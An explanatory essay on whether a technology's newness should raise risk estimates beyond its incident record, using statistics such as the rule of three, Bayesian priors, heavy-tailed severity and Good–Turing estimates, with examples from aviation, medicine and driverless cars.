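# Should a technology's novelty raise risk estimates beyond its observed incident counts?

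## What the question means

People who assess a technology's safety usually begin with how many crashes, failures or injuries it has caused, and over how much use. A new technology has little or no such record. Some people treat newness as a reason to rate it as riskier than its record suggests, while others regard that adjustment as prejudice against unfamiliar things. The disagreement comes up over aircraft, drugs, nuclear reactors and driverless cars. Part of it persists because people use "risk" for both an estimate of how often harm will happen and a judgement about how much care to take.

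If two technologies have no recorded incidents, but people have used one 100 times and the other 10 million times, almost anyone would rightly trust the second more. The amount of use is enough to explain that difference in trust. A technology that hurt someone once in every 1,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of getting through 100 uses without an incident, but would cause about 10,000 incidents in 10 million uses.

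Suppose a kettle with a new handle and a rocket with a new engine have each been used only 100 times and have identical incident records. Hardly anyone would give them the same chance of failing on the next use, so the difference between the estimates must come from something other than the record.

### Counts and rates

The *incident count* is the number of harmful events recorded so far. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as flights, patients, miles or reactor-years. The *incident rate* is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 1,047 hull losses (accidents after which the aircraft never flies again) in 998 million departures since 1959, or 1.05 per million departures.

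That division gives an observed rate, but the underlying incident rate is unknown and has to be estimated. The distinction hardly matters after almost a billion departures, but it matters a great deal when there have been few. Until July 2000 the supersonic Concorde had no hull losses, and many people thought its record the best of any airliner. Then one crash raised its rate from zero to 11.64 hull losses per million flights, the worst of any jetliner in service, according to Boeing statistics reported in *Concord Crash Leads to Misleading Numbers on Aircraft Safety* (Phillips, 2000). John Purvis, a former Boeing safety chief, put the fleet's total at fewer than 80,000 flights, though the published rate implies about 86,000. The Boeing 737 had crashed 77 times by then and still had an excellent record, because its fleet flew more hours in a week than all the Concordes had ever flown.

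An incident count gives a rate only when divided by exposure, such as miles driven. American companies that test or run automated vehicles must report their crashes to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. From those reports, Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 148 crashes of light vehicles in 2022, 295 in 2023 and 495 in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the crash rate fell by two thirds if the miles driven grew tenfold, but rose by two thirds if they only doubled. The reports don't show whether the vehicles became more dangerous, because companies don't have to report their miles, a gap NHTSA acknowledged in its *Summary Report* (2022).

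Waymo's exposure grew fast. Waymo (2023) described its first million miles with no human driver, and by the end of June 2026 the company had driven more than 270 million. But one company's miles cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for the whole industry. In 2026, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was still urging the agency to require standardized mileage reports.

The count also depends on someone's decision about what to include. In 97% of the rear-end crashes that Wiacek analysed, another vehicle had struck the automated one. Boeing lists zero hull losses for the 787, although an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled the accident's category and it therefore did not meet the criteria for inclusion. Counts of drug safety reports are even less precise. The US drug regulator, the FDA, cautions that nobody can calculate how common a side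 effect is from the reports it collects, because many events go unreported, some appear twice, and the drug may not have caused the event. Publicity and time on the market also influence whether anyone files a report, so a drug's newness can change the number of reports even when its danger stays the same.

### From a record to an estimate

When the record is short, an analyst has to use other information too. A *prior* is the probability distribution that the analyst gives to the incident rate before considering the technology's own record. For example, the analyst might assign a 90% chance to a rate of 1 incident per million uses and a 10% chance to a rate of 100 per million. The *expected rate* is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per million, almost eleven times the rate the analyst thinks most likely, because the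 unlikely higher rate contributes 10 of the 10.9.

Avoiding a prior is hard. Fullwood, Erdmann and colleagues (1977) considered equipment that either works or fails when an operator tries to use it, and pointed out that using "no prior information" amounts to assuming a mean failure probability of 50%. That is a strange assumption for a reactor's emergency shutdown equipment, which engineers build to be reliable.

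An *upper bound* is the highest incident rate consistent with the data at a stated confidence level. After 100 uses without an incident, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3 in 100, because a technology with that incident rate would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of no incidents in 100 uses. After 10 million uses without an incident, it is about 3 in 10 million. An upper bound is useful for setting safety margins but is a poor forecast. For example, boiling a kettle safely 100 times does not make it likely that 3 in every 100 future boilings will hurt someone.

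Priors often come from a *reference class*, the set of past cases whose record an analyst uses to estimate the risk of a new one. For a new supersonic airliner that has yet to carry a passenger, the estimate starts at 1.05 hull losses per million departures if the reference class is all the jets in Boeing's summary, and at 11.64 if it is the Concorde, a figure based on one crash. Phillips also gives an average of 15.51 for four early jets, the Comet, Caravelle, Trident and VC-10, and someone could argue that a radically new aircraft belongs with them. These starting points differ almost fifteenfold, and an analyst can't choose among them by arithmetic, because the choice depends on which resemblances affect safety.

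### Three senses of novelty

"New" can mean that a technology has a *short operating record*. The Boeing 747-8 has had no hull losses, but it has made fewer than a million departures. At the all-time average rate for jets, that many departures would produce about one loss at most, so having none is weak evidence of its safety. But the 747-8 is a lengthened version of an aircraft that airlines have flown since 1970, so engineers knew a good deal about it before its first flight.

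"New" can also mean an *unproven design*, one that has not yet been used enough to reveal its faults. The standard example is the early jets, such as the Boeing 707, which lost 6.51 aircraft per million departures, and the Douglas DC-8, which lost 5.91. Phillips attributes these rates partly to the difficulties of the early jet age. Another reason is that by 2000 most of the surviving aircraft flew in poorer countries, where crash rates tend to be higher for every type.

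A technology may also have an *unfamiliar way of causing harm*. A human driver's mistake stays with that driver, but vehicles in an automated fleet can share software, so a single fault can be present in all of them at once. A century of statistics on human drivers contains no example of a whole fleet suddenly developing the same fault. NHTSA mentions a prototype's crash that led to a recall of the driving software, a remedy that has no equivalent for human error.

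A technology can have one of these properties without the others. By 2000 the Concorde was old, having carried passengers for 24 years, but its operating record was short when measured in flights. A bridge of unproven design may threaten people in a familiar way, by collapsing. The properties also have different remedies. Further use lengthens a short record, and testing can expose the faults of an unproven design. When a technology causes harm in an unfamiliar way, years of use may reveal little if nobody is measuring the right thing.

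### Three claims about novelty

Arguments about new technology tend to run together three claims:

- **The uncertainty claim:** novelty widens the uncertainty about the incident rate.
- **The rate claim:** novelty raises the expected rate.
- **The caution claim:** novelty justifies more caution even at the same expected rate.

The uncertainty claim is the easiest to accept, at least for a short operating record, but the rate claim does not follow from it. If an established machine causes 10 incidents per million uses, and its replacement is equally likely to cause 1 or 19, the replacement's rate is far more uncertain, but its expected rate is still 10.

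Greater uncertainty about a rate can raise its expected value, because rates cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way. If an analyst's middle guess for a new machine is 1 incident per million uses, and the analyst thinks that guess could be ten times too high or ten times too low, equal weights on 0.1, 1 and 10 give an expected rate of 3.7. The added uncertainty raised the expected rate only because the analyst kept the middle guess at 1. If engineers designed the new machine to remove the main fault of the old one, the middle guess might deserve to be lower. Someone who defends the rate claim therefore needs an argument beyond uncertainty for where the middle guess belongs.

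A person can also accept the caution claim while denying the rate claim. Suppose two cities are each deciding whether to add a chemical to their water pipes to stop corrosion. The first city is considering an old chemical, which reliably causes 10 illnesses a year. The second is considering a new one, which has a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing 100 a year. Both chemicals have an expected rate of 10 illnesses a year. Each city values the protection of its pipes as much as preventing 15 illnesses a year, and each plans for two years. Neither can remove its chemical once it is added. Laboratory tests will show within a year whether the new chemical is harmful.

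| Choice | Expected net benefit over two years |
|---|---|
| Old chemical, start now | 10 |
| Old chemical, wait a year | 5 |
| New chemical, start now | 10 |
| New chemical, wait a year for the tests | 13.5 |

The first city should start at once and the second should wait. The second city loses a year of protection by waiting, but it can then refuse the chemical in the one case in ten where the tests go badly, and gain a benefit of 15 in the other nine. Its officials can decide to wait without believing that the new chemical is more dangerous on average.

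Economists call the gain from waiting, here 3.5, *quasi-option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing the forest later yields 140, while keeping it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. A government that waits to find out can therefore take the better option in either case. The decision rule is still expected value, so the result does not depend on any dislike of risk.

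The case for waiting depends on irreversibility and on the chance to learn. If the second city could learn nothing from the tests on the new chemical, waiting would bring it an expected benefit of 5 instead of 10. If the city could flush the chemical out again, the best plan would be to start immediately and stop if the tests went badly, for an expected benefit of 18.5, so the same uncertainty would favour early use. Delay can also do permanent harm, and the OECD chapter gives the example of postponing controls on greenhouse gases while the planet warms.

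There is little evidence so far on how much the caution claim matters in practice. The chapter cites Justus Wesseler, who suggested in 2000 that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive quasi-option value. It also cites a 2002 analysis of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

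An estimate, then, is a statement about how often harm will happen. A decision also depends on the benefits, the alternatives, whether anyone can undo the harm and what officials would learn by waiting. Officials who want a delay may be tempted to inflate the estimate, but doing so causes problems even when the delay is wise. If the second city's officials announced an expected rate of 20 illnesses, its hospitals would plan for the wrong number of patients, and a colleague who didn't know the figure already included a margin for caution might add another.

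### What would count as bias

Bias here means raising a risk estimate because a technology is new when neither the record of comparable new technologies nor the mechanism of harm supports the increase. Suppose that established medical pumps fail once in 1,000 uses, and that comparable pumps failed twice in 1,000 uses when they were new. An analyst who estimates 2 failures in 1,000 uses for the latest model is relying on evidence. If the analyst estimates 10 instead, the extra 8 are bias unless there is a further reason for them, such as a seal made of a material that softens at body temperature.

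The definition applies to estimates, so a city does not meet it just by waiting for its tests. Nor do people meet it merely by saying in a survey that new hazards frighten them more than old ones; someone would first have to compare their ratings with the evidence. People applying the definition can honestly disagree about which past cases are comparable and how well anyone understands the mechanism. These disagreements are hardest to settle where rare, very large events cause much of the harm, because the record of comparable cases may also be too short.

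Ignoring the early failures of comparable models is also an error. An analyst makes it by giving a new pump a rate of zero because it has hurt nobody yet, or 1 in 1,000 because that is the usual rate for pumps. Admirers of the Concorde made a similar mistake before its crash in July 2000, when they treated zero fatal accidents in some 80,000 flights as though the fleet had flown as much as the 737s.

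## What zero or few incidents show about the rate

The Concorde's admirers had about 80,000 flights without a fatal accident to go on, and a short calculation shows how little that proved. If p is the chance of an accident on one flight, the chance of a safe flight is 1 − p, and the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that gives such a record only a 5% chance:

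(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the Concorde, 3/80,000 is 37.5 accidents per million flights, more than twice the average rate of the Comet, Caravelle, Trident and VC-10. Its 80,000 flights without an accident were therefore too few to show whether it was one of the safest airliners in the world or one of the most dangerous.

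### What the bound means

The 3/n approximation works even for short records. After 20 uses without an incident, it gives an upper bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 14%. The 3 comes from the conventional choice of 95% confidence. At 50% confidence the bound is about 0.7/n, and at 99% it is about 4.6/n.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, collected reports of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The rule of three gave upper bounds ranging from 4 in 1,000 operations, for a report of about 750 patients, to 12 in 100, for a report of about 25. Eypasch points out that the higher bound does not mean the operation is more dangerous in the smaller series. Someone who used the bounds as estimates would rate one surgical team as 30 times as dangerous as another only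 because it had treated fewer patients, even though nothing in either record supports that difference.

The bound's 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, a bound calculated this way will fall below it at most 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that a particular technology's true rate has a 95% probability of lying below its bound. To calculate that probability, an analyst has to add a prior.

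The derivation also assumes that every use carries the same chance of harm, independently of the others. If a surgeon operates on the easiest patients first, or a thousand machines share one faulty program, n uses without harm are weaker evidence of a low rate than the derivation implies.

### Estimates that start from ignorance

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every possible rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any uses are observed. His *rule of succession* then gives an expected rate of 1/(n + 2) after n uses without an incident. A common alternative, the British statistician Harold Jeffreys's prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives an expected rate of 0.5/(n + 1).

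Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors are both *beta distributions*, which are easy to use because they can be treated as imaginary records. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* incidents in *a* + *b* uses. After *r* real incidents in *n* real uses, the expected rate is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's prior adds one imaginary incident in two uses, and Jeffreys's adds half an incident in one use.

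Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, objected to Laplace's prior, as Fullwood and colleagues had, because it starts from a 50% chance of failure. They instead chose the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which requires no prior. After n trials without a failure, this estimate is about 1/(2.5n).

| Method | After 10 clean uses | After 167 clean uses |
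|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 8.3% | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys | 4.5% | 0.30% |
| Quigley and Revie | 4.0% | 0.24% |
| Rule of three (an upper bound) | 30% | 1.8% |

Between 10 uses and 167, the gap between Laplace's estimate and Jeffreys's shrinks from almost 4 percentage points to 0.3. But the ratio of Laplace's estimate to Jeffreys's rises from 1.8 to 2.0, and it stays at about 2 however long the clean record becomes. The ratio persists because a clean record contains no incidents to outweigh the imaginary ones that each prior adds, whereas in most statistical problems the data eventually outweigh a vague prior.

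Breitung and Maes (2015) defend Laplace's rule in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*. They discuss a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of a set of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed. They recommend 1/(n + 2), partly because the rule's prior gives intervals that contain the true rate as often as they should, on average, and are as short as possible. But those averages give equal weight to every rate from 0 to 1, which is as unsuitable for pipeline joints as for reactor equipment.

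### A contrast agent with a clean record

An analyst who knows something about the technology can make a better estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give a medical example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists use contrast agents to make tissue show up on a scan. One long-used agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had such a reaction.

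The observed rate is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Neither figure helps much in choosing between the agents. If the new agent were exactly as harmful as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

Winkler and colleagues therefore used the old agent's rate, 0.15%, as the mean of their prior. They supposed that before seeing the report a doctor would be 95% sure that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%, five times the old rate. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgements and is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients who had no reaction gives 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, an expected rate of 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's. The 95th percentile of the updated distribution is 0.11%, which is also below the old agent's rate.

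### Why a weaker prior can give a lower estimate

The strength of a beta prior is the number of imaginary uses behind it. With prior mean m, prior strength s and n clean uses, the expected rate is

ms/(s + n)

In the example, m is 0.15% and n is 167. A strength of 28 gives an estimate of 0.022%. A strength of 5,000, which would suit an agent almost identical to the old one, gives 0.145%. The doctor who knew less about the new agent therefore gets the lower estimate, by a factor of almost seven.

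A record without incidents can lower an uncertain estimate more than a confident one, even if both start at the same expected rate. Suppose one doctor is certain that a new agent harms 0.15% of patients. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that it harms nobody and a 10% chance that it harms 1.5%. Both have an expected rate of 0.15%. After 167 patients are treated without harm, the first doctor's estimate is still 0.15%. An agent that harms 1.5% of patients would have only an 8% chance of producing that record, so the second doctor's probability that the agent is harmful falls from 10% to about 0.9%, and the expected rate falls to 0.013%. The second doctor's original estimate came entirely from the possibility of a high rate, and a record without harm is stronger evidence against high rates than low ones.

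The same thing happens with any prior. One use without an incident lowers the expected rate by V/(1 − m), where m is the prior's mean and V is its variance, a measure of how spread out it is. For a given mean, a wider spread makes the expected rate fall faster, and no clean record can raise it above m. So if m comes from a reference class, a short clean record is no reason to estimate a higher rate for the new technology than for that class.

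The figure of 0.022% is questionable, though. With a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance of a rate below 0.75%, the fitted beta distribution has to be concentrated near zero, and it gives about a two-in-three chance that the new agent harms fewer than one patient in a million. Few doctors would say they believed that of an untried drug, and for a doctor who didn't, 167 clean cases would lower the estimate by less. The estimate would still fall, but the size of the drop depends on how much probability the prior puts near zero, which nobody asked about.

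### When wider uncertainty raises the expected rate

Widening a distribution lowers its median if the mean stays fixed, and raises its mean if the median stays fixed. The second case occurred in the earlier example of a machine whose rate might be ten times higher or lower than the analyst's median estimate.

Suppose an engineer says that a new valve fails about once in a million uses, and that the true rate is as likely to be above that figure as below it. The figure is a median. Engineers often describe uncertainty of this kind with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean is then

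median × exp(σ²/2)

About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. If the engineer is 90% sure that the guess is within a factor of 10 of the true rate, σ is ln 10/1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the engineer is 90% sure only to within a factor of 100, σ doubles to 2.80 and the mean is about 50 times the median. With the median fixed at 1 failure per million uses, this added uncertainty raises the expected rate from about 2.7 per million to about 50.

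This is the best statistical argument for raising an estimate because a technology is new. But with the wider range, the engineer thinks there is a 92% chance that the true rate is below the expected rate of 50 failures per million uses. Almost nine tenths of that expected rate comes from the 5% chance that the valve fails more than 100 times per million uses, and the engineer probably knows least about that part of the range. Modest testing also removes most of the increase. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the expected rate falls to about 6 per million, because if the rate were very high, the valve would probably have failed by then.

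Much disagreement about novelty could therefore arise because some analysts start from a mean and others from a median. An expert's best guess is usually something like a median. A reference class can supply a mean, but an analyst has to calculate the right one. Suppose nine of ten past designs failed once per million uses and stayed in service for 10 million uses each. The tenth failed 100 times per million, and its makers withdrew it after 100,000 uses. Pooling the records gives 100 failures in 90.1 million uses, or 1.1 per million. But the relevant figure for someone about to try an eleventh design is the average across designs, which is 10.9 per million. Bad designs tend to leave service early, so they add few uses to a pooled record. An analyst who bases the estimate for a new design on the pooled rate of the survivors will set the mean too low. How often new designs turn out like the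 tenth has to be estimated from the failure histories of particular technologies.

### Candid and conservative estimates

Many analysts prefer to err on the high side. Winkler and colleagues argue against this habit. The question was personal for one of them, Smith, whose newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder.

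The answer depends on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had never given a false positive. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. At that false-positive rate, testing 250,000 babies would produce about 58 false alarms and one true one, so Casey's chance of having the disorder would be a little under 2%. Someone had chosen the high false-positive rate to be careful, but it lowered the estimated chance that Casey was sick.

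The authors consulted medical experts and chose a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 clean results brought the expected false-positive rate to 1 in 14,000. That implies about 18 false alarms for each true one, and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder, roughly three times the "conservative" answer. Using the observed rate of zero would have implied that she was certain to have it. The authors conclude that analysts should be candid about the inputs and report the whole distribution. Whether a higher or lower rate is the cautious choice depends on what the estimate is for.

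A hospital that treats 1.8% as the new contrast agent's rate of serious reactions would expect 1,800 in 100,000 patients, and would keep the old agent, which causes 150. Under the paper's prior, it would expect 22 with the new agent. Even a prior with a strength of 5,000 gives 145. If either prior is right, using the padded estimate of 1.8% leads the hospital to choose the agent that harms more patients on average.

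Padding can also be added twice, once in the decision rule and once in the estimate. Suppose the hospital is wary of new drugs and will switch only if the new agent's rate is at most half the old agent's 0.15%, or 0.075%. The unpadded estimate of 0.022% passes that test. If the hospital has no such rule but its statistician reports the upper 95% point, 0.11%, the hospital still switches because 0.11% is below 0.15%. But if the statistician reports 0.11% and the hospital also requires the rate to be halved, the new agent fails. Either precaution alone would have allowed the switch, and nobody decided that using both was appropriate.

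Adding the upper bounds for a machine's components overstates its failure rate by more as the number of components grows. If a machine has ten components, any of which can stop it, and each has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives each component an upper bound of 0.3%. The ten bounds add up to 3%. But if every component really failed 0.3% of the time, each would have about a 5% chance of passing all its tests, and the chance of all ten doing so would be about one in ten trillion. The 95% upper bound for the whole machine is about 0.3%, a tenth of the sum.

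Caution is easier to see and debate when it is part of the decision rather than the risk estimate. An upper bound is still useful for questions about bounds, such as whether driverless cars have a long enough record to rule out a particular incident rate.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate in the United States was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it was similar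 to the human rate, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since covered the required distance by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier. At about 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. The human death rate has also risen. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put it at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which lowers the required distance to 250 million miles.

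But the 275 million miles had to be free of deaths, and Waymo's miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo turning into a parking lot, fell into the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A third man died in Dallas in August 2026 when a car threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News reported, but that was after the mileage count ended.

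Other people's driving seems to have set off all three crashes. An analyst could leave them out, but would then have to leave out blameless human drivers too, and the human death rate includes them. If the analyst counts every death, the target moves:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
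| 3 | 646 million |

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.3 deaths. If the two deaths before July 2026 were the only ones, Waymo's fleet did slightly better than that, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths 37% of the time. The comparison also slightly disadvantages Waymo, because official figures count each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while this count includes every death in a crash that involved a Waymo car. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of fatalities.

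The informative approach gives a similar result. An analyst who started from the human rate, with a prior worth one death in 83 million miles, would add two deaths and 271 million miles and get about 0.85 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about 30% below the human rate, though the estimate is very uncertain in both directions.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes because there are more of them. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Even the 95% upper bound on a count of 3, which is 7.75, is only 13% of the human figure. Waymo had 183 crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers. Deaths may not have fallen in proportion. If Waymo had cut deaths by 95% as well, the most likely number in 271 million miles would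 be zero, and at least two people died, though two deaths are too few to settle the question.

Outsiders have partly confirmed these results. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports up to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% below the human one in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but slightly above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers judged the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of what happened.

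All of this concerns one company. Some American firms report crashes but not miles, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but its rate can't be calculated either because the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI. In April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault that affects many cars at once breaks the assumption that each mile is an independent trial.

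The other assumption, that the rate stays the same, is doubtful too. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. Pooling makes earlier releases the reference class for the current one, which is reasonable if updates mostly fix faults but less so after a major redesign.

Driving conditions change as well as software. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small. In November 2026 California ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A bound on the freeway crash rate has to use freeway miles for n. Street miles can affect the estimate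 only through the prior, and an analyst has to decide how much weight to give them, since they don't include freeway speeds or freeway construction zones.

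## Harms too rare or too large to have appeared yet

A fleet's expected harm per mile is its crash rate multiplied by the average severity of a crash. A short record can be as misleading about severity as about the rate, so even an analyst who knew the crash rate exactly could not say how much harm the fleet would do.

The problem is worst when severity has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events cause much of the total harm. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 accidents at a certain type of plant kill one person, and the remaining one kills 10,000. The true average is about 11 deaths per accident, but no record of 100 accidents can give an average close to that. Such a record has a 90% chance of including no large accident, which gives an average of 1, and a 9% chance of including exactly one, which gives an average of about 101.

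### How much harm lies beyond the worst incident so far

Statisticians often model heavy tails with a *Pareto distribution*. If the smallest incident has severity L, the chance that an incident is worse than x is

P(severity > x) = (L/x)^α

The *tail exponent*, α, determines how quickly incidents become rarer with severity. Doubling the severity makes an incident 8 times as rare when α is 3, but only 2.3 times as rare when α is 1.2. The average severity is αL/(α − 1), where L is the minimum severity. This average is 1.5L when α is 3 and 6L when α is 1.2.

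Incidents worse than some severity K contribute αL^α K^(1−α)/(α − 1) to that average, which is the integral of severity times probability density above K. Their share of the average is therefore (L/K)^(α−1).

Now let K be the typical largest of n incidents, which is the severity that one incident in n exceeds. Then (L/K)^α = 1/n, so L/K = n^(−1/α), and the share of average harm that lies beyond the largest incident is

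n^(−(α − 1)/α)

If the smallest incident costs $1 million, the formula gives these results:

| Tail exponent | Incidents so far | Typical worst incident | Share of average harm beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 | $46 million | 46% |
| 1.2 | 10,000 | $2.2 billion | 22% |
| 3 | 100 | $4.6 million | 5% |

With a tail exponent of 1.2, a record a hundred times as long only halves the hidden share, which is the share of expected harm that comes from incidents larger than any recorded so far. In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) averages over every possible size of the largest recorded incident instead of using its typical size, which lowers the hidden share from 46% to 43%.

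The chance that the next incident will be worse than all n before it is 1/(n + 1), whether the tail is heavy or thin. The tail affects how much worse it will be. Under a Pareto distribution, an incident that breaks the record is on average α/(α − 1) times as bad as the old record. That is 1.5 times when α is 3, and 6 times when α is 1.2, which gives a heavier tail.

In Taleb's simulation, with an exponent of 1.25 and 1,000 incidents, the observed average was too low about 80% of the time, because most records contain no freak event. This doesn't justify adding 46% to every observed average. The few records that do contain a freak event overstate the true figure by so much that, averaged over many records, the observed average is correct.

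*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies the same idea to deaths in war. They fitted a heavy tail to the historical record, capped it at the world's population, and calculated the average it implied. When they included smaller wars in their data, this average was almost three times the observed one.

### Kinds of incident that nobody has seen

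A record may also be missing whole kinds of incident. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem as wartime codebreakers, and Good published the solution in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (all incidents)

If investigators have sorted 40 incidents into kinds, and 8 of the incidents are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 8/40, or 20%. This is because 8 of the 40 incidents, when each is compared with the other 39, would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

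The estimate assumes that incidents are independent. If one bad shipment of parts caused the same failure in 20 of the 40, those 20 are closer to a single observation. Counting them as one leaves 21 incidents, of which 9 are now the only one of their kind, and raises the estimate to 9/21, or 43%. The estimate also assumes that the mix of causes stays the same, which fails if a new group of customers uses the machine differently. Finally, it depends on how investigators classify incidents, since few will be unique if most are filed under "operator error" and all will be if each is described in enough detail.

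Forty incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 40 incidents means a typical error of up to about 12 percentage points. With no incidents, the estimate is undefined (0/0).

Still, the method can show why the expected incident rate of a repaired machine should be above zero. If the 40 incidents happened in a million uses, incidents of new kinds should occur about 8 times in the next million. If engineers fixed every known fault without adding any, the repaired version would have no recorded incidents at first, but its expected rate would still be about 8 per million.

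*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) presents a related method for deciding when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. Li and colleagues sorted the failures in about 5,000 real coding sessions into 538 kinds, then drew sessions at random to simulate testing. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of producing a new kind of failure. The method doesn't account for severity, so a failure that loses a file counts the same as one that destroys a company. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

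### When the safety calculation may be wrong

For a disaster that has never happened, analysts often calculate a probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

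P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. For that reader, the possibility of a flaw adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's figure and accounts for almost all of the risk.

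The chance that the report contains a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

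Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. That analysis involved about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

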